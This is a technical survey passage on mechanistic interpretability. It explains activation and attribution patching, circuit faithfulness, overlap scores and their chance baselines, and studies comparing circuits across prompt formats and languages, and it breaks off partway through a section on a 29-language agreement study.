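# Measuring circuit overlap across prompt conditions and languages

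## Circuits, patching and what "the same mechanism" can mean

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, and how. On language models, much of this work consists of finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one task, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. After finding a circuit with one set of prompts, researchers often claim that the model uses "the same circuit" when they reword the prompt, change its format or translate it. Each way of posing the task is a condition. Whether such a claim holds depends partly on the measurement and partly on what "same" means, and people have used the word in at least four ways.

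### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind today's AI assistants, each token position has a running total called the residual stream, which starts as that vector. Each layer adds to the stream twice. First, attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one and brings over a weighted mix of what it reads there. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the contents of each position separately. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream at any depth is the input vector plus everything the heads and MLP layers have written so far, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed. At the end, the model converts the stream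 at the last position into logits, which are raw scores for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

Circuit research treats a model's computation as a graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, and each edge carries one node's output to another node's input. Since every node writes into the shared stream, every node has an edge to every node downstream of it. GPT-2 small, an old model with 12 layers of 12 heads that circuit researchers still study more than any other, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanism" for the organisation of activations and transformations that produces the behaviour. A circuit is one way of describing a mechanism, and a list of nodes and edges can leave out much of it.

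### Two tasks

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

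Their explanation involves 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which carry out the main steps. Duplicate token heads at the second "John" detect that this name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence and make later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

In subject-verb agreement (SVA), the model has to produce a verb form that matches the subject. After "The keys on the cabinet", it should give "are" or "have" a higher probability than "is" or "has". The score is the probability it gives to verbs that agree minus the probability it gives to verbs that don't.

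Both tasks come with matched pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt differs from the normal, or clean, prompt in one detail that changes the correct answer. For SVA, "The key on the cabinet" is the corrupted version of "The keys on the cabinet".

### Activation patching

Activation patching means replacing an internal activation in one run with the activation from another run and measuring how the output changes. In *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary". GPT-2 small's logit for "Mary" is 3.34 higher than its logit for "John" on the clean prompt and 3.20 lower on the corrupted prompt.

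The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves every activation. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt, overwrites one activation with its saved clean value, and lets the run continue. The overwritten activation could be, for example, the residual stream at the second name as it enters layer 5. Suppose this patch raises the logit difference from −3.20 to 1.70, and the clean prompt's logit difference is 3.34. The patch has then recovered (1.70 + 3.20) / (3.34 + 3.20), or about 0.75, of the gap between the two prompts. A value of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and 1 would mean a full recovery.

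Repeating this at every layer and position shows where patches have an effect. On average over eight prompts, patching at the second name in the early layers recovers nearly the whole gap. Around layers 7 and 8 the information moves to the last token, and after that only patches there help. Patching one head at a time identifies a set of heads that includes three of the four Wang and colleagues had labelled S-inhibition heads.

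Patching only finds parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If both prompts are in English and call for a name, patching misses the parts that detect those properties, because they behave the same way in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" into "The Colosseum is in" locates where the model stores the language of the prompt, whereas patching from "The Louvre is in" shows how it handles the landmark. Testing whether English and Italian share a recall circuit therefore requires a Colosseum–Louvre pair in each language. If the pairs vary different details, the circuits may differ for that reason alone.

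The other is the direction of patching. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests which activations are enough to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests which ones the behaviour needs. The results can differ completely. If a component C fires only when A and B both do, restoring A alone has no effect, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs just one of them, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, but corrupting A alone has no effect. Two studies of the same circuit could therefore identify different components as important.

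### Attribution patching

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small takes one run per edge for each pair of prompts, and larger models are worse. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut that needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover every possible patch. The backward pass gives the gradient, i.e. how steeply the score would change for a tiny change in each activation. Multiplying that slope by the actual difference between the clean and corrupted activations gives an estimate of what the patch would do. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges, hence the name edge attribution patching (EAP):

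estimated effect = (z′ − z) · g

Here z and z′ are the activations that the edge carries on the clean and corrupted prompts, and g is the gradient at the receiving node's input on the clean prompt. The researcher ranks the edges by the size of this number and keeps the top ones as the circuit.

EAP's estimate is a linear approximation, and sometimes a poor one. On a task of completing documentation for Python code, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with true patching effects and found an R² of only 0.27. Flat slopes are a particular problem. For example, the score might rise one for one with an edge's activation up to 1 and then level off. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting the edge lowers the score by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

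EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced (IG stands for integrated gradients), takes the gradient at several blends of the two prompts and averages:

estimated effect = (z′ − z) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

With five steps, and assuming the activation changes evenly with the blend, the imaginary edge takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes at these values are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimated loss is 0.8. This is much closer to the true value but takes about five times the computation.

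### Faithfulness

A ranking of edges says nothing about whether the chosen ones can do the task. For that, researchers measure faithfulness: the share of the model's clean-versus-corrupted behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. To ablate a part is to replace its activation with one that lacks the relevant information. Hanna and colleagues run the clean prompt but feed every edge outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted prompt, and then compute

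faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score and b and b′ are the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. Take the tutorial's averages for IOI, b = 3.55 and b′ = −3.55, and suppose that a circuit scores 2.13. Its faithfulness is (2.13 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 5.68 / 7.10 = 0.80. (A circuit with no preference between the names would still get 0.5 on this pair, so the number needs careful reading.) Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, which they reported as 87% of its performance.

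Measuring faithfulness also reveals errors in the faster estimates of patching effects. On SVA, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, without which little else in the circuit works. EAP-IG did not have this problem. On IOI, though, both methods levelled off at around 0.6 with the logit difference as the score, while circuits found by actual patching soon passed 0.8. Such errors also affect comparisons between conditions. If the estimate is wrong in only one of two languages, the circuits will look different even if the model processes both in the same way.

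### Four claims in one phrase

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits a mechanistic explanation into a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (the parts of the network that run it). Claims about "the same circuit" tend to shift between the two, so it helps to separate four such claims.

| Claim | What would have to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
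| Shared parts | The same nodes or edges matter in both conditions | Overlap scores; comparisons of important heads |
| Shared jobs | Those parts do the same thing in both conditions | Attention patterns; tests of what each head reads and writes |
| Sufficiency | The circuit from one condition can do the task in the other | Circuit transfer: measuring that circuit's faithfulness on the other condition's prompts |
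| Exchangeable states | An internal state from one condition works in the other | Interchange interventions: patching activations between conditions and checking for the predicted answer |

Circuit transfer and interchange interventions are easy to confuse. Circuit transfer applies only the list of nodes and edges from one condition to the other, and all the activations come from the condition under test. An interchange intervention copies activations from one condition into the other.

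Two prompt conditions can use the same components with opposite encodings, as in a made-up two-part model that does a version of IOI. Part A detects which of two names occurs twice and writes a number. Part B reads the number and outputs the other name. On ordinary prose, A writes +1 if the first name repeats and −1 if the second does. On bulleted lists, A uses the opposite signs, and B, which also receives information about the format, reverses its reading to match. The model answers correctly in both conditions, and removing either part ruins its performance in both. The circuits therefore overlap perfectly, and the prose circuit is fully faithful on lists. A verbal description of what each part does would also be the same for both conditions.

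On a prose prompt in which the second name repeats, A outputs −1. If the two conditions shared a code, patching that output into a list prompt in which the first name repeats should switch the answer. The answer does not change, because A's output on the list prompt was already −1. Shared parts and sufficiency hold here, but exchangeable states does not.

The opposite case is just as easy to build. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits that have no parts in common, either of which can produce the answer. Suppose one handles English prompts and the other French. The circuits have zero overlap and neither transfers to the other language, yet both run the same algorithm. If they also write the same code into the same place in the residual stream, a researcher could swap the stream at that point between languages and get exactly the predicted answers, even though the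 circuits share no heads upstream.

In real models, different parts can fill the same role, sometimes in different ways. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They identified eight of these backup heads. Four closely resembled the name movers, while the rest behaved differently. One, for instance, seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

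The same head can also have different functions in different circuits. Induction heads are named for continuing repeated text. After seeing A followed by B, they predict B the next time A appears. In the IOI circuit, they help to signal where the repeated name first appeared. A study that counted shared heads between IOI and a text-repetition task would score them as a match despite this difference. Evidence for shared function therefore has to come from functional tests, such as the one Wang and colleagues ran on the name movers. They simulated each head attending fully to a name and checked whether its output ranked that name among the top five tokens. For the name movers, it did so more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

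A circuit can be sufficient for two tasks even if the tasks don't share a mechanism. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) demonstrates this with a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding (questions about which object is in which box). The single circuit found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this dataset had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding, as good as or better than the circuits found on each task alone. Those single-task circuits failed on each other's task, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the binding circuit. The mixed circuit worked on both tasks because it combined parts of two different mechanisms, and a circuit that works in two languages might do so for the same reason.

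Correct answers in both conditions don't establish any of the four claims. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes small networks, all trained to add numbers as on a clock face, that reach correct sums by qualitatively different algorithms. There is also no experiment that settles how finely to divide a model's computation into circuits. Nanda imagines a model that has learned to put a capital letter after a full stop, using a separate neuron for each letter of the alphabet, and asks whether that is one circuit or 26.

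Many different circuits can reproduce the same network's behaviour, which makes low overlap hard to interpret. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), and then checked every possible circuit in it. Eighty-five reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each had on average more than 500 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. If a search method returned one of the 85 in one condition and another in the next, the overlap could be low although nothing in the network had changed. Nobody can run such a count on a language model, and the numbers might differ there. But size alone does not seem to solve the problem. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

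## Overlap scores for nodes and edges, and how much overlap chance produces

The simplest way to show that two conditions share parts is to find a circuit in each, count the nodes or edges that the circuits have in common, and express the overlap as a score between 0 and 1. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how large the circuits are, what cut-off was used to include nodes or edges, and what score two unrelated circuits would get.

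### Four scores

The most common score is intersection over union (IoU), also known as Jaccard similarity. It divides the number of elements the two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose the English and French circuits have 100 edges each and share 60. They contain 140 different edges in total, so the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. The overlap coefficient, sometimes called intersection over minimum, divides by the size of the smaller circuit instead, which gives 60/100, or 0.60.

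For two circuits of equal size that share a fraction s of their edges, the two scores are related by

IoU = s / (2 − s)

*Circuit Compositions* (2024) studies a model that edits strings and reports IoUs between 0.36 and 0.42 for its reversing, swapping and shifting circuits, with overlap coefficients around 0.60, about what the formula predicts. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compares the circuits behind a model's response to low and high anchor numbers in a prompt. About two thirds of each circuit also appeared in the other, which corresponds to an IoU of only 0.5.

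The other two scores start from a ranking or from the importance scores themselves.

| Score | Computation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | Shared elements / elements in either circuit | How much each element matters; whether low agreement comes only from unequal size |
| Overlap coefficient | Shared elements / size of the smaller circuit | How much each element matters; everything else in the larger circuit |
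| Top-n overlap | Elements in both top-n lists / n | Order within the top n; everything below it |
| Correlation | Pearson correlation of importance scores, or Kendall correlation of ranks, over all elements | Which elements belong to a circuit at all |

The first three also usually leave out the sign of an effect. Researchers tend to rank edges by absolute score, so that the circuit includes parts that work against the right answer. An edge that helps in English and does equal harm in French then counts as shared.

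A correlation of signed scores would reveal that difference, but it would also include tens of thousands of edges that barely affect the task. Hanna and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared estimated edge scores with true patching effects. EAP's scores had a higher Kendall correlation with the true effects than EAP-IG's did, although EAP-IG found more faithful circuits. EAP-IG had the higher top-n overlap, but only for n below about 50.

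### What chance produces

Suppose a model has N edges and each of two circuits takes a random fraction p of them. Each circuit then has pN edges. Any edge in the first has probability p of being in the second, so they share p²N edges on average. The two together contain 2pN − p²N different edges, because adding their sizes counts the shared edges twice. Dividing the first number by the second gives

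chance IoU ≈ p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

The approximation is very close when the sets are large. In GPT-2 small, 5% of the 32,491 edges is about 1,625. Two unrelated sets of that size share about 81 edges, which gives an IoU of 0.026. Rai and colleagues found mean IoUs of 0.30 to 0.66 between top-5% circuits for variants of one task, well above this chance level.

For nodes, the chance value can be far higher. GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP layers, and a node typically enters the node set if at least one chosen edge touches it. If two unrelated edge sets each touch a random 60% of the nodes, each node set contains about 94 nodes. The two sets share about 56, which gives an IoU of 0.43. The same pair of circuits can therefore score 0.026 on edges and 0.43 on nodes by chance alone.

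Some gap between node IoU and edge IoU would appear even between random edge sets. This complicates the common interpretation of such a gap, that two tasks use the same components but route information between them differently. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) interpret their results this way in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, and they may be right. They studied models that grade text, and in Gemma-3-12B node IoU was well above edge IoU at every cut-off.

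Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, measured how grouping edges by head affects chance overlap. They trained transformers to predict steps of proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. Overlap is calculated the same way for two models as for two prompt conditions. Two random sets of ten heads, one from each model's 1,024, would have an IoU of about 0.005. When Sheng and Fu instead drew up to ten edges at random from each model, favouring heads with many edges, and compared the heads those edges belonged to, the average IoU was 0.25.

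The baseline also depends on the number of candidates. In another of their comparisons, dense and sparse models with eight layers had an IoU of 0.14 between their top groups of connections, while models with four layers had 0.41. Random draws from the same candidates gave 0.14 for eight layers and 0.39 for four, so nearly all of the difference between the two depths came from the baseline.

A baseline must use the same formula as the score. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) examines circuits made of 5% of a model's individual parameters and reports that 13% to 18% of one circuit also lay in another. The chance value for this fraction is 5%, because a random 5% of the parameters should contain 5% of any circuit. As IoUs, the same results would be about 0.07 to 0.10, and the chance value would be 0.026. Comparing an IoU of 0.07 with a baseline of 5% would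 make the overlap look close to random, when it is well over twice the chance level.

### Unequal sizes

Suppose a 300-edge circuit lies wholly inside a 1,000-edge one. The IoU is 300/1,000, or 0.30, but the overlap coefficient is 1 because it measures only how much of the smaller circuit the larger one contains. Whether the two conditions rely on the same set of parts also depends on the 700 extra edges, which lower the IoU but not the overlap coefficient.

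The IoU of two circuits cannot exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger. This limit matters whenever researchers choose circuits by faithfulness, since some tasks need more edges than others. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) took the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness on each task in five models. On average, the SVA circuit had 0.71% of the model's edges, and the circuit for a task about the colours of objects had 3.00%. At those sizes, the IoU would be at most 0.24, even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller.

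The overlap coefficient has the opposite weakness, because its chance value is the fraction of the model that the larger circuit covers. If one circuit covers 90% of the nodes, about 90% of any other circuit will lie inside it by chance. Recall, the share of one circuit's edges that another circuit also contains, has the same problem. When Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle computed recall in both directions for every pair of tasks, it mostly depended on circuit size, with large circuits containing much of the others and small circuits containing little.

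### Where to cut the ranking

Giving every circuit the same number of edges removes the size problem but makes the result depend on that number. For example, a made-up model has 12 edges, A to L. In prose prompts, their order of importance is A B C D E F G H I J K L. In list prompts, it is B A I J K C D E F G H L.

| n | Edges in both top-n lists | Top-n overlap | Top-n overlap expected by chance | IoU |
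|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 5 | A, B | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 8 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 12 | all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The circuits are identical when only the top two edges are included, but mostly different when the top five are. Going from five to eight edges nearly doubles the IoU, but this isn't evidence of a shared mechanism, because the top-n overlap is slightly below chance at both five and eight edges.

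Reporting overlap at several cut-offs is an easy way to check that a result doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85. In Qwen3-8B, arithmetic and language tasks had largely separate circuits under all three definitions. Another option is rank-biased overlap, which averages the top-n overlap over successive cut-offs and gives the early ones more weight. Sheng and Fu applied it to circuits extracted twice from the same sparse model. The IoU of the top ten groups was 0.80, barely above the 0.77 from random draws, presumably because there were only slightly more than ten candidates. Rank-biased overlap was 0.88, against 0.41 for shuffled rankings, so the two rankings agreed much more than chance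 would produce, which could not be seen from the IoU.

The tie-breaking rule can affect overlap even more than the cut-off. In their main comparison of dense and sparse models, Sheng and Fu ranked heads by their number of connections in the circuit, and many heads tied. When the software broke ties in order of head number, the two top-ten lists had an IoU of 0.666. Random tie-breaking on the same circuits and counts gave 0.028. Most of the apparent agreement came from the fixed numbering, which placed the same tied heads first in both models.

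### Why random circuits are a weak baseline

To test whether an overlap is larger than chance, researchers often use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Let the model have N edges, of which K are in the first circuit. If the second circuit consists of n edges drawn blindly, the probability that exactly k of them are also in the first is

P(k) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

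where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding up these probabilities for the observed k and every larger value gives the p-value.

In a graph with thousands of edges, very small overlaps pass this test. Two random 5% circuits in GPT-2 small share 81 edges on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. A pair that shared 115 edges would have a p-value below 0.001 but an IoU of only 0.037. A significant result is evidence that two circuits share more edges than chance would produce, but it doesn't come close to showing that they are the same.

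The test also wrongly assumes that every edge is equally likely to be in a circuit. A circuit has to connect the input to the logits, and some components matter for almost every task. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found that nearly all their task pairs overlapped significantly by this test, although the median IoU was just 0.11. Every circuit included all the model's MLP layers, and most of the edges common to all tasks ran from one MLP layer to another. They called this the "MLP backbone". It does not account for all the overlap, since the median IoU was still 0.10 after they removed the common part.

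The problem is clearer in node circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models. They selected the top 10% of heads and MLP layers for each prompt, then defined a task's circuit as those selected for at least half the prompts. With EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. A team that found the same IoU between English and French versions of one task, and compared it only with random sets, might well have concluded that the two versions shared a circuit.

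In the two Gemma 2 models, these circuits were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP layers. Only 26 of the 2B model's 234 nodes are MLP layers, so two circuits that each consist of 23 MLP layers must share at least 20 of them, giving an IoU of at least 0.77. In a hypergeometric test over all 234 nodes, the expected overlap would be about two nodes, so the p-value would be tiny even if the circuits shared only the minimum 20.

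A better random baseline can correct for some of this by drawing the same number of heads and MLP layers as the real circuits contain, or by favouring elements that score highly. In Sheng and Fu's comparison of dense and sparse models, the IoU between groups of connections was 0.163. This was significant against uniform draws, which averaged 0.126 (p = 0.04), but not against draws weighted by each group's importance, which averaged 0.155 (p = 0.32).

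### Unrelated tasks as controls

Comparing against a circuit for an unrelated task, found with the same method and cut-off in the same model, accounts for many of the uninteresting reasons two circuits overlap, which are hard to list in advance. Suppose the English and French circuits for IOI have an IoU of 0.40, random circuits score 0.03, and the English IOI circuit scores 0.35 against the circuit for recalling capitals in French. The random score suggests that the two IOI circuits share a lot, but the capitals score shows that most of this overlap has nothing to do with identifying indirect objects.

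The control task should cross the same boundary as the main comparison. For an English–French comparison, recalling capitals in English would be a poor control, because two English tasks can share parts that handle English, which an English–French pair cannot. A control that is too similar to the main task may share the mechanism under study and make a real match look unremarkable.

The circuits being compared also have to be found with the same method, because the method can affect the overlap more than the task does. Li and Subramani used both EAP-IG and relevance patching, which replaces the ordinary gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the model. On the same task, circuits from the two methods had an IoU of only 0.23, less than half the average between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

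The components shared by circuits for unrelated tasks do matter to the model, so the overlap is more than an artefact of counting. When Li and Subramani ablated the EAP-IG circuit for a task, accuracy on that task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they ablated the circuits for other tasks. The importance of the shared components thus explains little about how the model solves any one task. Feldhus and colleagues compared the overlap between grading tasks with a random-edge baseline as the lower reference point and the overlap between circuits from two halves of the same data as the upper one. They also used factual recall circuits as an outside reference, but only for two recall tasks in two models.

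### Weighting elements by importance

All the scores based on sets treat a vital edge and a marginal one alike. Kisako and colleagues suspect that a few high-impact edges support several of their tasks, in which case a low IoU would understate what the tasks share. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle propose weighted recall as one remedy. To measure how much of circuit B appears in circuit A, it gives each edge the importance it has for B's task:

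weighted recall = total importance of B's edges that are also in A / total importance of B's edges

Say B has ten edges, one with a score of 9 and nine with a score of 1 each, for a total of 18. If A contains only the first edge, ordinary recall is 0.1 and weighted recall is 9/18, or 0.5. If A contains only the other nine, ordinary recall is 0.9 but weighted recall is again 0.5. Weighted recall accounts for each edge's score but not for how edges depend on each other. A missing edge might be one that the rest depend on, like the edge from the input to the first MLP layer in SVA.

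*MINAR* (2026), which looks for circuits in networks trained to run classical algorithms, uses a weighted IoU that weights each edge by the absolute value of its model parameter. That parameter is the same for every task, so a strong connection counts heavily even in tasks where it contributes little. Weighting edges by importance scores avoids this problem, but the scores need rescaling before comparing tasks, since one task's scores may be in logits and another's in probabilities.

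Other proposed measures don't use a cut-off. A weighted graph edit distance adds up the differences between the two conditions' scores over every edge, and cosine similarity compares the full lists of scores as vectors. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found in pilot experiments that both measures gave very similar results for all circuits. They suspect the edge scores are the cause, because EAP and EAP-IG estimate the order of edges better than the size of their effects.

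Comparing circuits across papers would require authors to publish the scores of all edges, as Hanna and colleagues encourage, instead of only a diagram or list of the chosen ones. An edge missing from one circuit may have fallen just below the cut-off or had no effect at all, and readers can't tell which from a list. They would also need the signs of the scores, the prompts and the performance measure. For the highest-ranked edges, authors could add directly measured patching effects, which would avoid the errors in the estimates.

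## Comparing important attention heads across languages

Studies that compare languages often score how much each attention head, rather than each edge, matters in each language, then correlate the scores between languages. This avoids choosing a cut-off for the circuit, but the correlation can be high for reasons that have little to do with the task.

### The same task in English and Chinese

In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model uses the same heads for a task that works the same way in two languages. They had ChatGPT translate IOI prompts into Chinese and native speakers check the translations. Their multilingual model was BLOOM-560M, a small model from 2022. It preferred the right name on every English prompt and 95% of the Chinese ones.

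They scored the heads with a method that Ferrando and Voita introduced in *Information Flow Routes* (2024). It starts from the residual stream at the last token and works backwards. At each step, the stream y is a sum of vectors z₁, z₂ and so on, which come from the heads, the MLP layer and the stream's earlier contents. The importance of each vector depends on how close it is to the sum:

proximity(zⱼ) = max(‖y‖ − ‖zⱼ − y‖, 0)

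importance(zⱼ) = proximity(zⱼ) / total proximity of all the vectors

Here ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If y is (3, 1) and its two parts are (3, 0) and (0, 1), the proximities are 3 and 1, so the importances are 0.75 and 0.25. The method keeps every contribution whose importance is above a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.03, then repeats the step at the source of each one. A head is active on a prompt if the method keeps at least one of its contributions.

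Information flow routes need no corrupted prompt, so they also work in languages where there is no suitable pair of clean and corrupted prompts. However, they pick up everything that feeds into the prediction, including heads that do the same thing on any text. They also involve no intervention, so they can't show whether the answer depends on a head that contributes a lot to the residual stream.

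Zhang and colleagues counted how often each head was active on 50 examples per language. Across all heads, these frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese IOI. As a control, they compared English IOI with an unrelated English task, putting verbs into the past tense, and found a correlation of 0.48.

Much of the 0.72 is therefore not specific to IOI. Heads that are inactive in both languages also raise the correlation. Suppose 80% of a model's heads are never active in either language, and the other 20% are active in both, with frequencies that have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Even if the frequencies of the active heads are unrelated between the languages, the correlation over all heads is 0.88.

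The control accounts for part of this, and having both of its tasks in English should, if anything, raise the 0.48. But its two tasks also differ in prompt layout, which could explain some of the gap between 0.72 and 0.48. The Chinese IOI prompts are translations of the English ones and mention the same people in much the same order, whereas the past-tense prompts are built quite differently.

A better control would keep the IOI sentence structure but remove the task. Ferrando and Voita did this for GPT-2 small, in English only, using prompts with three different names so that no name repeats. Several heads outside the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found were active on nearly every IOI prompt. These heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted each head's activation frequency on the three-name prompts from its frequency on IOI prompts. Doing the same subtraction in English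 and Chinese before computing the correlation would show how much of the 0.72 is specific to IOI. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many heads shared between English IOI and their control were also shared with Chinese IOI. They suggest that these heads matter for a wide range of tasks, and leave the quantitative test to later work.

Their other evidence from BLOOM is stronger. IOI has corrupted prompts in both languages, so they could also use path patching, a form of activation patching in which the patch reaches only one chosen downstream component. They then repeated Wang and colleagues' tests of what each head does. Most of the important heads were the same in the two languages and had the same roles, which matched those in GPT-2 small. This supports the view that the two languages share the heads' functions as well as the heads themselves. The paper's claim that BLOOM uses a single circuit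 for both languages goes a little further than this evidence, since some heads appeared in only one language's circuit. They also used the same procedure to find an IOI circuit for English and Chinese in a second multilingual model, Qwen2-0.5B-instruct.

### Two models with no language in common

The shared heads in BLOOM could result from training on both languages at once, so Zhang and colleagues compared two single-language models with the same architecture, GPT-2 small for English and a distilled version of CPM for Chinese. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.5% of prompts, and CPM did so on 84.5%. The right name was the top prediction on 97.5% of prompts for GPT-2 small but only 57.5% for CPM.

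GPT-2 small and CPM both had duplicate token heads, induction heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers, connected in broadly the same way. For example, ablating CPM's S-inhibition head made its name movers promote both names instead of favouring the correct one. The circuits differed near the output, where GPT-2 small had negative name movers, which lower the logits of names. CPM instead had a copy suppression head, which lowers the logit of the repeated name and takes its information directly from the duplicate token heads rather than the S-inhibition heads.

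It isn't meaningful to ask whether GPT-2 and CPM share components, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary in each model. Head 5 of layer 5 in GPT-2 has no special relation to head 5 of layer 5 in CPM, and the two models' patching results looked quite different when laid out by layer and head. Their algorithms can still be compared, and the comparison shows that similar algorithms can develop without any shared training. Finding the same algorithm in two languages is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a multilingual model reuses components. However, Zhang and colleagues searched CPM using the head classes and tests that Wang and colleagues had developed for GPT-2, and such a search is better at finding familiar roles than unfamiliar ones.

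### The past tense, which Chinese verbs do not mark

The past-tense task uses prompts like "Now I visit. Yesterday I also", which should continue with "visited". In the Chinese version, the verb has the same form in both sentences, so changing the tense doesn't change the correct answer, and there are no clean and corrupted prompts to patch between. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran path patching only on the English prompts and used information flow routes to compare the languages. They switched to Qwen2-0.5B-instruct because BLOOM did badly on the Chinese prompts.

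In the early layers, many of the same heads were active in both languages. Far fewer were shared in the later layers, and almost no heads in layers 19 and 20 were often active in Chinese. Path patching in English identified two heads in layer 19 that promote past-tense words in general. After Zhang and colleagues ablated both, English present-tense forms rose by an average of 83 places in the model's ranking of next tokens, while the correct past-tense forms hardly changed rank. In Chinese, the correct verb rose by about 5 places. Three heads in layer 21, which promote the particular verb in the prompt, mattered in both languages. Without them, Chinese verbs fell by an average of 202 places, English past-tense forms by 142, and English present-tense forms by 221.

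The clearest difference was in the MLP layers, which the paper calls feed-forward networks. Ablating the last few of them had these effects:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English: past form ranked above present form | 97% | 47% |
| English: correct verb is the top prediction | 58% | 18% |
| Chinese: correct verb is the top prediction | about 25% | 24% |

The 47% is about what guessing between two forms would give. The model still tended to predict some form of the right verb, or a related word, but could no longer predict the correct tense. In Chinese, the change is about one verb out of 62.

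Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model largely uses the same circuit for both languages and adds MLP layers to inflect the verb in English. But the Chinese task requires only copying, so the two conditions differ both in language and in whether the verb has to change. An English prompt that requires only copying, such as "Today I visit. Now I also", would help separate these two differences. The model's low score in Chinese is another problem, because the routes found there mostly come from prompts it got wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one pair of languages and only a few phenomena.

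### Agreement in 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied present-tense subject-verb agreement in far more languages and, in English, varied whether the verb has to change. Of the 29 languages, 24 change the verb with the subject in the cases tested, and Gidi and colleagues call these conjugating languages. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish do not, and English does so only in the third person singular. The six models had 3 to 9 billion parameters and came from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

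The prompts looked like an entry in a grammar book: "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", followed by the verb. The corrupted prompt had a different pronoun. Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs that the model conjugated correctly and, in conjugating languages, only those whose two forms differed in just the last token. They then patched one head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run, using 50 prompts for each contrast, and scored each head in two ways:

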